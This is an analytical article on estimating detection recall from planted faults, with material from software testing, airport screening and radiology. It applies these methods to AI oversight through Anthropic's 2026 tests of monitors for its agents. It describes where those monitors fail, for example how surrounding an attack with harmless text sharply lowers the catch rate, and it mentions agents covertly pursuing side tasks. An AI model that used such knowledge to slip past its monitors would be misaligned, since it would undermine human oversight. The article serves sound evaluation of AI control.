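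For Mills's estimate, planted bugs don't have to look real as long as tests catch them as often as real ones. The mutants of Space were crude mechanical edits, but in the 2005 experiment tests caught them about as often as its real bugs. Some researchers have used machine learning to plant faults whose code resembles that of real ones. In *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) point out that this work implicitly equates looking real with being realistic.

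### Kinds of bug that nobody planted

Just and colleagues examined the 95 real bugs that were not coupled to mutants. For 32 of them, a better or additional rule for generating mutants would have helped. For the other 63, about one in six of all the real bugs, they could not think of a suitable rule. In 37 of those cases the algorithm was wrong, and developers had to modify or rewrite it. Others came from code that should not have been there, or from calling the wrong one of two similar functions.

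Planted bugs can omit some kinds of real bugs, which is a separate problem from being easier or harder to find. A tester can correct for a different mix of kinds by measuring a detection rate for each kind, but will have no rate for a kind they never planted.

Suppose that one in six of the real bugs in Mills's example belong to kinds that nobody planted, and that testers find 80% of the rest. Testers then find between 67% and 83% of all real bugs, depending on how many of the unplanted kinds they catch. The 40 real bugs they found therefore imply a total of 48 to 60, with 8 to 20 remaining. Planting another thousand bugs of the same kinds as before would not narrow this range. Calculating the range also requires knowing the one-in-six share, which Just and colleagues could work out only because they had hundreds of real bugs to sort.

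### The Good–Turing estimate

It is sometimes possible to estimate how common the unseen kinds are without knowing what they are. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. In a sample of n observations, let s be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

s / n

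Suppose users trying out a program before release run into bugs 200 times, and 12 of the bugs come up only once. The chance that the next encounter involves a new bug is then about 12/200, or 6%.

This works because 12 of the 200 encounters involve a bug that appears in none of the other 199. Each of those 12, or 6% of the total, would have revealed a new bug if it had come last, so the next encounter should have about a 6% chance of revealing one.

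The estimate is slightly too high on average, because each check uses 199 other encounters instead of 200. If a kind makes up a share p of all encounters, the chance that n encounters include none of that kind is (1 − p)^n. The expected chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all kinds. The expected value of s/n is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n − 1) over all kinds, which is slightly larger.

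*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes s/n as an upper bound for developers deciding whether to release a program. It models the bugs seen once as draws from an infinite set of bugs so rare that no two users ever encounter the same one. Under this model, s/n is the maximum-likelihood estimate of that set's share, the value that makes the observed sample most probable. Some of the bugs seen once are actually more common ones that happened to appear only once, so the estimate tends to be too high.

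This is much weaker than a 95% upper bound. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, s/n was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples of 25 encounters and 57% of samples of 50. This rose to 89% for samples of 100, but about 89% of all samples that size already included all 20 bugs, so s/n could not be too low. When a bug was still missing, the estimate was nearly always too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that s/n is noisy and suggest that developers may also want to bound its sampling error.

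The exact binomial method is a simple way to get a true 95% bound. The developer finalizes the list of known bugs, then collects a fresh sample of encounters and counts how many involve a bug not on the list. If 299 independent encounters include none, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an encounter involves an unlisted bug is 1%.

Both calculations apply only to the version of the program that the users tried. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that s/n automatically covers bugs hidden behind other bugs, since a user can't reach a hidden bug without first meeting the one in front of it. That holds only until the developer fixes the bug in front. If every user hits the same crash at login, no bug appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, but fixing the crash might expose a bug that affects half of them.

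The observations also have to come from real use. Automatic crash reports can record how many users each bug affects. A public list of bugs usually can't, because people tend to file each bug once however many users it affects, so s/n would be close to 100% for almost any program. Developers also use the formula with fuzzers, tools that feed a program many automatically generated inputs. It then estimates how likely the fuzzer's next input is to reveal something new, which may be very different from how likely a user's next input is to do so.

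When a tester invents the attacks, the formula's estimate reflects only the tester's choices, not how often a real attack would be of a new kind. If the tester plants 200 attacks, ten of each of 20 kinds, no kind appears exactly once and the estimate is 0%. If all 200 are of different kinds, the estimate is 100%.

A sample of real attacks would be the right input, but at present it would be tiny. Five attacks of five different kinds would give an estimate of 100%. Even a larger sample could leave out attacks that the monitor missed, because they may never be discovered. Crash reports mostly avoid this problem because a program's crash is usually obvious. If the monitor always misses some kind of attack and nobody else notices it, that kind adds nothing to s or n, however common it is.

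## Planted threats in airport baggage screening: how rarity affects human reviewers

People tend to miss more of what they seldom see, unlike a software test, which catches or misses a given bug no matter how rare bugs are. This matters for AI monitoring because people review a monitor's alerts, and hardly any of them are real attacks. Airport security officers have a similar job, and many countries require airports to plant test items in the baggage these officers screen.

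### How threat image projection works

At an airport checkpoint, a screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and decides whether it might contain a prohibited item. Real threats are rare, so many airports use threat image projection, software that merges a stored X-ray picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the projected threat, the software reveals that it was not real. The software records every response and calculates the screener's hit rate, or recall, which is the share of projected threats that the screener detected.

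Airports use screeners' hit rates on planted threats to find those who need more training. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate cannot screen bags until they have had remedial training and passed a test. As with planted bugs, the hit rate can be a fair way to compare screeners even if it is a poor estimate of the share of real weapons they catch.

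Hit rates are usually high. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% or 90%, and Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average of 88% at a European airport, where they also asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 projected images. By these ratings, 34% of the airport's projected images had a positioning fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

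A screener who notices a fault can report the threat without having recognized the weapon. But faults of this kind can't account for much of the 88%. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, their hit rate r on the other 66% would satisfy

0.34 × 1 + 0.66 × r = 0.88

which gives r = 0.82. If they missed some of the unrealistic images, r would be higher. Even the 82%, though, applies only to the weapons in the software's library and to screeners who meet projected threats regularly.

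### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, and they were much quicker to answer that there was no tool. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with realistic X-ray images of baggage. The miss rate rose from 20% when half the bags contained a target to 46% when 2% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

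The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In another of the 2005 experiments, volunteers missed 11% of targets when their kind appeared in 44% of pictures, 25% when it appeared in 10%, and 52% when it appeared in 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar result from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

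Part of the explanation is that people want stronger evidence before they report something rare. Signal detection theory describes this by supposing that each item produces some amount of suspicion, x, in the person looking at it. In the simplest version, x has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 for harmless items and d′ for threats. The person reports a threat when x exceeds a threshold t, so

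false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − d′)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The distance d′ is the person's sensitivity, or how well they can tell threats from harmless items. The threshold sets their criterion, or how much evidence they demand. With d′ = 2, a threshold of 1 gives a false-positive rate and a miss rate of 16% each. Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers the false-positive rate to 7% and raises the miss rate to 31%, even though the person is just as good at telling the two apart.

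Someone who thought all errors equally bad would be right to raise the threshold when threats are rare. If a share π of items are threats, the threshold that minimizes the total number of errors is

t = d′/2 + ln((1 − π)/π) / d′

With d′ = 2, this threshold is 1 when half the items are threats and 3.3 when 1% are. At 3.3, the person would miss 90% of the threats. Such a high threshold makes sense for deciding whether a light in the sky was a flying saucer, but not for looking for bombs, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

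*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

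People also stop looking sooner. Eye-movement studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute misses of rare targets to lapses of attention instead.

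People may also see the target just after pressing the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), asked 20 volunteers to look for tools and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. When 2% of displays contained tools, the volunteers without the key missed 31% of the tools. Those with the key missed 27% before corrections and 10% after. Such slips seem more likely in baggage screening, where screeners spend an average of 3 to 5 seconds on an image, than in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They are presumably even less likely when someone is reading a long transcript.

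Some experiments found no increase in misses. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither radiologists nor novices missed more lesions when lesions were rare. Gur and colleagues (2003) found that rarity did not affect how well radiologists separated diseased from healthy images across all possible thresholds. When they reanalyzed the data in 2008, however, they found that rarity had changed the readers' confidence ratings in a way that fits a shift in criterion. A study that measures only how well readers separate the two kinds of images can therefore fail to detect a criterion shift, which affects the miss rate.

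### Trained people at work

Rarity also affects professionals. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested US airport screeners on five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners detected more threats in the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

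The closest parallel to planting attacks among real alerts is a hospital study. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 healthy ones, under fictitious names, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported noticing that a planted mammogram was out of place. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study.

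The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The 30% figure is imprecise because it comes from 15 misses in 50 cancers, but its exact two-sided 95% interval, 18% to 45%, excludes 12%.

The false-positive rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. By the formulas above, a change in threshold large enough to explain that difference would have raised the miss rate only from 12% to about 17%. The rest of the increase in misses may be due to less thorough searching or to chance, because both of the clinic's rates come from just 50 scans.

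Besides prevalence, the two settings also differed in whether the radiologists knew they were being tested. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should have tried harder with what they took to be real patients. That seems plausible, though people who know they are being tested may try harder too. Whatever the cause, a hospital that relied on the laboratory session would have estimated its radiologists' recall at 88%, when it was about 70% in ordinary work.

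### How planting can change recall

Planting threats to measure recall makes threats less rare, and reviewers may then detect more of them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this by asking students to find a letter T among Ls. In the control condition, 25 of 250 displays contained a T. In another condition, the experimenters mixed in 50 more displays, all containing a T, and pointed out the T after each response. This raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. The students found more of the original 25 Ts than in the control condition, without noticeably more false alarms.

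In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, planting raised recall on the original targets from 68% to 76%. Another experiment tested whether the feedback was necessary. The results suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, not from feedback alone.

A tester who plants many threats for a week may therefore measure a recall that reviewers have only during that week or for a while afterwards. The measured recall can be accurate for the planted threats and still overstate recall on identical real threats at other times. This problem is separate from a difficulty mismatch, and making the planted threats more realistic does not solve it.

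An airport that plants threats permanently has less of this problem, because planting is part of ordinary work. Becker and colleagues suggest that threat image projection may directly improve the detection of real threats, but the benefit might not extend to every kind of threat. In one experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were the same letter, recall on the other letter did not improve. An airport could therefore have a high hit rate on the weapons in its library while gaining nothing on weapons that look different.

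Most other remedies have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven, including having people respond more slowly or search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. In other studies, showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help. In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cancers did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

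Feedback can also make people miss more targets. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that nothing was there. Feedback from threat image projection instead reminds screeners that threats do appear.

### The covert airport tests of 2015

Investigators can also test a checkpoint by sending someone through it with a prohibited item. ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). Government officials confirmed the figure, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015).

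The number was leaked, and CFR's *How Not to Red Team* (2016) says it was never supposed to become public. The department's inspector general, whose office ran the tests, gave no number when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. His testimony, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015), said the results were classified but called them "disappointing and troubling". It also said the tests took place at eight airports, whereas news reports had said dozens.

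If the leaked figure is right, the checkpoints detected 3 of 70 items, or 4.3%. The exact two-sided 95% interval for their recall is 0.9% to 12.0%, which puts the miss rate between 88.0% and 99.1%. This interval assumes the 70 tests were independent, but tests by the same auditors at the same few airports probably shared some causes of failure, so the real uncertainty is greater. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 4% and a hit rate of 88%.

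The results probably differ mainly because the two tests measured different things. A projected threat tests whether a screener recognizes a weapon that is already on the screen. Roth said his office tested the whole checkpoint and found failures in technology, procedures and human performance. If a machine fails to pick up an item or staff skip a step, the checkpoint fails a covert test, but no screener's hit rate goes down.

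Rarity may have contributed, since covert tests are far less common than projected threats, but it probably wasn't the main cause. In most of the experiments above, people missed 30% to 52% of the rarest targets. Even in the game with ultra-rare items, they missed 73%, compared with 96% in the covert tests.

Accounts of the testers' skill conflict, which weakens it as an explanation for the gap. Fishel and colleagues described them as "Red Teams" who set out to beat the system, but Roth said that they were auditors with no special knowledge or training. However, the testers chose how to carry each item, whereas projection software adds a weapon to a bag that someone else packed. The 88% comes from a single European airport, so differences in staff or equipment may also explain some of the gap.

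Both figures could be correct. The 70 covert tests are more informative about how likely a checkpoint is to stop an armed passenger than any number of projected images, because the tests include every step. Roth said his office would continue covert testing and report the results to the subcommittee. The government classifies validated results, so the public has no official miss rate for judging whether checkpoints have improved.

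### Planting attacks among a monitor's alerts

An automated monitor that scores each transcript separately isn't affected by earlier ones, so a tester can run hundreds of planted attacks through it in an afternoon. The people who review its alerts have to be tested more slowly, because frequent planted attacks could make them more alert than usual. The experiments above used pictures, so their percentages may not apply to reading transcripts. But the hospital study suggests that the effect can occur in careful professional work, and real cases may be even rarer among alerts about AI agents than among mammograms.

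In the earlier example, a company's reviewers read about 10,000 alerts, of which 4 are real attacks. Planting more attacks among these alerts lets the tester collect results faster, but it makes the reviewers' work less like their ordinary work.

| Planted attacks per 10,000 ordinary alerts | Share of all alerts that are attacks | Ordinary alerts needed for 100 planted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
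| None | 0.04% | |
| 6 | 0.1% | About 167,000 |
| 20 | 0.24% | 50,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 100 |

If reviewers catch about 70 of 100 planted attacks, the margin of error on their recall is about 9 percentage points. It is unclear how rare planted attacks must be for the measured recall to be realistic. Evans and colleagues considered a rise in prevalence from 0.3% to 1% too small to matter. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew with the difference in prevalence measured in percentage points, which would also make a rise from 0.04% to 1% unimportant. But none of the studies Caruso and colleagues combined went below 1%, and in the game with illegal items, recall was far lower for targets that appeared less than 0.15% of the time than for those that appeared more than 1%. A company could check whether the rate matters by planting at two rates and comparing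 reviewers' recall. Until then, the lower rate is the safer choice.

Reviewers can know that the company plants attacks, as the radiologists knew they had joined a study, but they shouldn't know when an attack is coming or which alerts contain one. In the hospital, the radiologists learned that a scan was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it. Similarly, a company could wait until a reviewer has recorded a decision and reveal the planted attack before anyone acts on the decision. Also telling reviewers which planted attacks they missed might improve their work, but it would remind them that attacks occur, which could raise the recall that the test measures.

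The company should report the reviewers' recall separately from the monitor's, because a combined figure would not show whether the monitor had failed to flag an attack or a person had dismissed the alert. It should also report the rate of planting. Reviewers see only what the monitor flags, so their test should use planted attacks that the monitor has flagged. The company would still need some tests like the covert ones at airports, in which it plants attacks in the agents' ordinary traffic to find failures at any stage between the agent's action and the final human decision.

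## Anthropic's 2026 tests of its internal monitors: small samples and several stages

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) includes test results for the monitors that read transcripts from the company's own agents. The report assesses the risk that Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, would do serious damage on its own initiative. Staff were using the model heavily as an autonomous agent, and the company relied partly on the monitors to notice misbehaviour. Many of the tests used only a handful of attacks, and nearly all measured a single stage of a multi-stage process.

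### From transcript to researcher

Anthropic had two monitors, both running on its model Claude Opus 4.6. One read only what an agent produced, including its extended thinking, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The other also read the agent's input, such as the user's instructions. Together they covered most of the work that agents did inside the company, but they read only a sample of some traffic.

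A second stage then filtered out common kinds of false alarm and summarized the rest, so that the most worrying cases reached researchers. The researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and escalated any that needed investigation.

Few flags got that far. The monitor that read inputs flagged about 1% of the traffic it saw, and the second stage filtered out 95% of those flags. For every million items, the monitor would flag about 10,000 and the second stage would keep about 500, before the summaries narrowed them further.

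Discarding so many flags is safe only if the filter distinguishes attacks from false alarms. To check this, Anthropic inserted five attack transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise into one day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four of them. A filter that kept 5% of flags at random would surface at least four of the five only about 3 times in 100,000, so this one clearly favours attacks, though five cases are too few to show by how much.

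### Bounds from a handful of attacks

Some of the April results include counts, so a reader can calculate a 95% lower bound on recall for each of them. That bound is one minus the exact binomial upper bound on the miss rate.

| Test | Caught | Observed recall | 95% lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models trained to undermine Anthropic (output-only monitor) | 3 of 3 | 100% | 37% |
| Internal red-team transcripts (monitor that reads inputs) | 5 of 5 | 100% | 55% |
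| The same five transcripts (second stage) | 4 of 5 | 80% | 34% |
| Internal transcripts chosen for reckless or risky behaviour (monitor that reads inputs) | 5 of 7 | 71% | 34% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench transcripts (monitor that reads inputs) | 64 of 69 | 93% | 85% |

In the last test, Mythos Preview had a side objective and achieved it in all 69 transcripts. Anthropic reports a 93% catch rate, which must mean 64 of the 69 were caught.

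The first four tests give little evidence of how good the monitors are. A monitor that misses 45% of attacks would still catch five out of five about one time in twenty. Small tests are also a poor way to compare monitors. Anthropic had recently replaced a monitor that gave its verdict straight away with one that reasons in writing first. The new monitor caught one more of the five red-team transcripts than the old one (5 rather than 4) and one fewer of the seven reckless ones (5 rather than 6).

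On the 69 Minimal-LinuxBench transcripts, by contrast, the newer monitor caught 64 and the older one 48. That gap is too large to put down to chance, but part of it may come from the newer monitor flagging more readily, since it also flagged 1% of ordinary traffic compared with 0.3% for the older one. A rough estimate from the signal detection formulas used for baggage screeners is that lowering the older monitor's threshold until it flagged 1% of traffic would have raised its recall on this set from 70% to about 83%. The newer monitor's remaining ten-point lead looks like a real improvement in telling attacks from harmless work.

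Other results are percentages without sample sizes. For example, the newer monitor flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts showing dangerous or scheming behaviour. The lower bound on recall would be 74% if that set had 10 transcripts and 97% if it had 100.

Some of the published fractions also count something other than transcripts. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. Anthropic scored the medium-effort attacks by strategy, and the newer monitor got 7.5 out of 10. The half point shows that the scores are graded judgements, so the binomial formula does not apply to them.

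### Recall depends heavily on the test set

Sampling error is the smaller problem. The monitor's recall differs much more between test sets than chance would explain.

| Test set | Older monitor | Newer monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic dangerous or scheming transcripts | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent using extended thinking | 94% | 97% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent not using it | 89% | 94% |
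| Minimal-LinuxBench | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard | 90% | 87% |
| MonitorBench Hard, with 200,000 tokens of harmless text added | 68% | 63% |
| MonitorBench Hard, with 400,000 tokens of harmless text around the attack | 5% | 32% |

SHADE-Arena is a benchmark in which an agent attempts a harmful side task while doing its assigned task, and MonitorBench is a benchmark for monitors. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The newer monitor's recall ranges from 32% to 100% in this table, and it was close to zero for the strongest attack that METR's tester devised. Larger samples would not show which row's attacks are most like real ones.

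The last row probably exaggerates the effect of length in practice. Anthropic points out that it normally runs the monitor many times over a long transcript, so a single reading with so much text around the attack is less like its usual setup. On a separate internal set, the newer monitor caught 87% of attacks with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of harmless text added, so length apparently matters much less on some sets than on others. A tester who used only short transcripts would not learn how length affects the monitor, and long transcripts are common when agents work for hours.

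Some of the spread comes from what counts as one test. The output-only monitor flagged 96% of a set of SHADE-Arena conversations, but only 72% of a set of single synthetic outputs. A conversation gives a monitor several chances to raise a flag. If each harmful output had an independent 72% chance of being flagged, a conversation with three of them would be flagged at least once 98% of the time. The two sets also differ in content, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it does mean that recall per conversation and recall per output aren't directly comparable.

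### Twenty attacks run three times

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so testers often run it more than once. For MonitorBench Hard, Anthropic ran the monitor three times on each of 20 attacks. The newer monitor's 87% is therefore 52 catches in 60 runs. If these were 60 independent tests, the lower bound on recall would be 77%.

They are not independent, because an attack that is hard to spot on the first run is still hard on the third. To see how much this matters, score each run 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, so that one run has variance σ² = r(1 − r), where r is the recall. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs on the same attack. The total score from m runs on one attack then has variance

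mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent runs, the variance would be just mσ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and it measures how much the correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tests that would be equally informative. With three runs per attack and a correlation of 0.8,

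design effect = 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.8 = 2.6

effective sample size = 60 / 2.6 ≈ 23

Catching 20 of 23 attacks is also a recall of 87%, but the lower bound is 70% instead of 77%.

The 0.8 is an assumption, since Anthropic published only the totals. It means that after missing an attack once, the monitor has an 83% chance of missing it on the next run, compared with 13% if the runs were independent. Other values give the following:

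| Correlation between runs on the same attack | Effective number of tests |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 23 |
| 1 | 20 |

The correlation was below 1. If the three runs of each attack had always agreed, the number of catches would have been a multiple of three, but it was 52. A tester who has the results for each attack can estimate the correlation directly, or can count only the first run of each attack and accept a sample of 20.

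Extra runs on the same attacks soon stop helping, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of attacks divided by ρ, here 20/0.8 = 25. Running the monitor a thousand times on each of the 20 attacks would estimate the miss rate no more precisely than running it once on each of 25 different attacks. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how consistent the monitor is.

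The versions with harmless text added reuse the same 20 attacks, so they don't enlarge the sample either. But reuse helps in measuring the effect of the added text, because the attacks themselves stay the same. Even if a tester ignores that overlap and treats each version as 23 separate tests, the fall from 87% to 32% is more than four standard errors, and the fall from 87% to 63% is about two.

The same problem arises when different attacks have a common origin. Five transcripts from one red-teaming exercise may reflect only a few people's ideas. Anthropic made some of its synthetic outputs by prompting a model to take on a misaligned persona, and a thousand outputs from similar prompts could share features that make them all easy to catch, or all hard. The 69 Minimal-LinuxBench transcripts all come from one model on one benchmark. If they consisted of three attempts at each of 23 tasks,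 with a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same task, they would give about as much information as 35 independent tests. A published recall figure is easier to judge if the tester also reports how many distinct tasks, authors and prompts produced the attacks.

### Recall for the whole pipeline

A monitor's flag is useful only if someone acts on it. In two incidents during internal use, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of Anthropic's computing jobs. A monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage surfaced neither, so the catch rate would be 2 of 2 if we count flags and 0 of 2 if we count what researchers saw through the pipeline. Both incidents were accidents rather than attacks, and Anthropic says the pipeline did surface several of the most important dangerous actions from the same period, along with some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

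End-to-end recall is the share of all attacks that a person ends up recognizing. It is a product of four rates:

end-to-end recall = coverage × monitor's recall × second stage's recall × reviewers' recall

Coverage here is the share of attacks that occur in traffic the monitors read. Every later rate applies only to attacks that got through the earlier stages. Suppose coverage is 80%, the monitor flags 90% of the attacks it reads, the second stage passes on 80% of those, and reviewers recognize 70% of what reaches them. Reviewers would then recognize only about 40% of all attacks, even though each rate is at least 70%.

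Multiplying recalls that are not conditional on the earlier stages gives the wrong overall recall. Suppose half of all attacks are blatant and half are subtle, and the monitor and the filter each catch every blatant attack and half of the subtle ones. Tested separately on all the attacks, each stage has a recall of 75%, and 75% of 75% is 56%. But the two stages together catch all the blatant attacks and a quarter of the subtle ones, which is 62.5% of all attacks. The filter's conditional recall is 83%, because the attacks that reach it are mostly blatant. The product can also be too high. If the filter instead caught every subtle attack and half of the blatant ones, its separate recall would still be 75%, but the two stages together would catch 50%.

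Multiplying also does badly with confidence bounds. Take the April results for the five red-team transcripts, which the newer monitor flagged 5 times out of 5 and the second stage surfaced 4 times out of 5. A bound on the product fails if either of its parts fails, so to keep the total risk of error at 5%, the tester allows each part 2.5%. The 97.5% lower bounds are 47.8% for the monitor and 28.4% for the second stage, and

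0.478 × 0.284 ≈ 0.14

So the tester could claim only that the two stages together catch at least 14% of such attacks. If the tester instead inserts the same five transcripts before the first stage and four come out of the second, the lower bound is 34%.

The multiplied bound is lower because it allows for both stages being near their worst plausible recall at once. The gap shrinks with larger samples but does not disappear. If a monitor flags 95 of 100 planted attacks and the second stage passes on 90 of those 95, multiplying the two stages' lower bounds gives 78%, while calculating one lower bound from the 90 of 100 attacks that made it through both stages gives 84%.

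It is therefore better to plant attacks at the start and count them at the end. A record of where each planted attack stopped also gives the conditional recall of every stage. Anthropic's test of the second stage comes close to such an end-to-end test, but its 34% figure does not include coverage or the researchers' own judgement. Anthropic also says it ran no end-to-end red-teaming with adversarially generated transcripts.

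A full test would be slow because it uses the researchers' time. If the pipeline missed at most five of fifty planted attacks, that would support a claim of at least 80% end-to-end recall. A pipeline with a true recall of 90% would pass this test about 62% of the time, and one with 95% would pass 96% of the time. Planting all fifty attacks in one week could double the researchers' reading and, as in the prevalence experiments, might make them unusually alert. At two a week, planted attacks would make up about 4% of what they read, but the test would last 25 weeks.

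In that time the pipeline would probably change. Anthropic regularly updates the filters in its second stage, and in April it did so without measuring the effect on recall. A 25-week result would be an average over several versions, some no longer in use. Retesting the automated stages takes much less time, so a company could run a new batch of planted attacks through them after every update and use the slow test only for the reviewers.

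### Whether catching one attack is enough

Anthropic argues that a model that attacks at all would probably do so more than once, and that catching one attempt would let the company investigate and undo the damage. It does not claim that its monitors catch every attack. If recall is 80% and misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one attack is 96% when there are two and over 99% when there are three.

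The independence assumption matters here for the same reason as in repeated tests. If the misses have a correlation of 0.8, the chance of missing both of two attacks is

0.2² + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.168

so the monitor catches at least one of them 83% of the time, barely better than with a single attack. A model that tries much the same thing twice may well get the same verdict twice.

The claim that there would be several attacks is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic supports it with a calculation in which the model attacks independently, with probability p, at each of n good opportunities. The chance of exactly one attack is greatest when p = 1/n, and even then it is only

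(1 − 1/n)^(n − 1)

which is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as n grows. The model is therefore more likely than not to attack either never or at least twice. But "never" accounts for much of that. With many opportunities and p = 1/n, a model attacks zero times 37% of the time, once 37% of the time and more than once 26% of the time. Among models that attack at all, only 42% do so again.

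| Average number of attacks | Chance of more than one, given at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 1 | 42% |
| 3 | 84% |

The argument works for a model that is often willing to attack but provides little reassurance about one that rarely is, so recall on a single attack still matters. Anthropic's best guess is that this recall is high for most of the risks it considers.

People may also misjudge what the monitor catches. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, thezvi doubts that the warning signs of serious misalignment would look different from the misbehaviour that companies already detect and tolerate. If they look the same, a researcher might read the right transcript, dismiss it as another case of a model cutting corners, and move on. That would count as a miss by the reviewers in the formula for end-to-end recall.

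### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI similarly criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to human review. The April report gives one such result, 4 of 5, but the test is too small to do much to address the criticism. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how effective offline monitoring is overall at either Anthropic or OpenAI from what the companies have published.

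It recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the fraction of those that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they might face.

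The first three supply the factors of end-to-end recall, with the monitor and the second stage combined into one. The breakdown by type of deployment is useful because recall depends on the share of attacks that are monitored, which can differ from the share of outputs. Suppose one type of deployment produces 90% of a company's outputs and another produces the rest, and the company monitors 95% of outputs in the first and 60% in the second. It monitors 91.5% of outputs overall, but if attacks were split evenly between the two types, it would monitor only 77.5% of attacks.

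Time belongs on the list because Anthropic relies on offline monitoring mainly for harm that it can reverse, and some of that harm becomes permanent if it isn't caught soon enough. A pipeline that finds 80% of attacks eventually but only 50% within a day has a recall of 50% for damage that becomes permanent after a day. Measuring how quickly the pipeline finds attacks requires planting them in live traffic, since a batch test on stored transcripts doesn't reproduce real delays.

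GovAI says the second and third figures are informative only if the fifth condition holds. The range of recall in Anthropic's tests supports this. A company that satisfied the first four recommendations could still report nearly any end-to-end recall it liked by choosing which kind of attack to plant. Reporting results separately for each kind would make that harder.

### Changes by August 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low".

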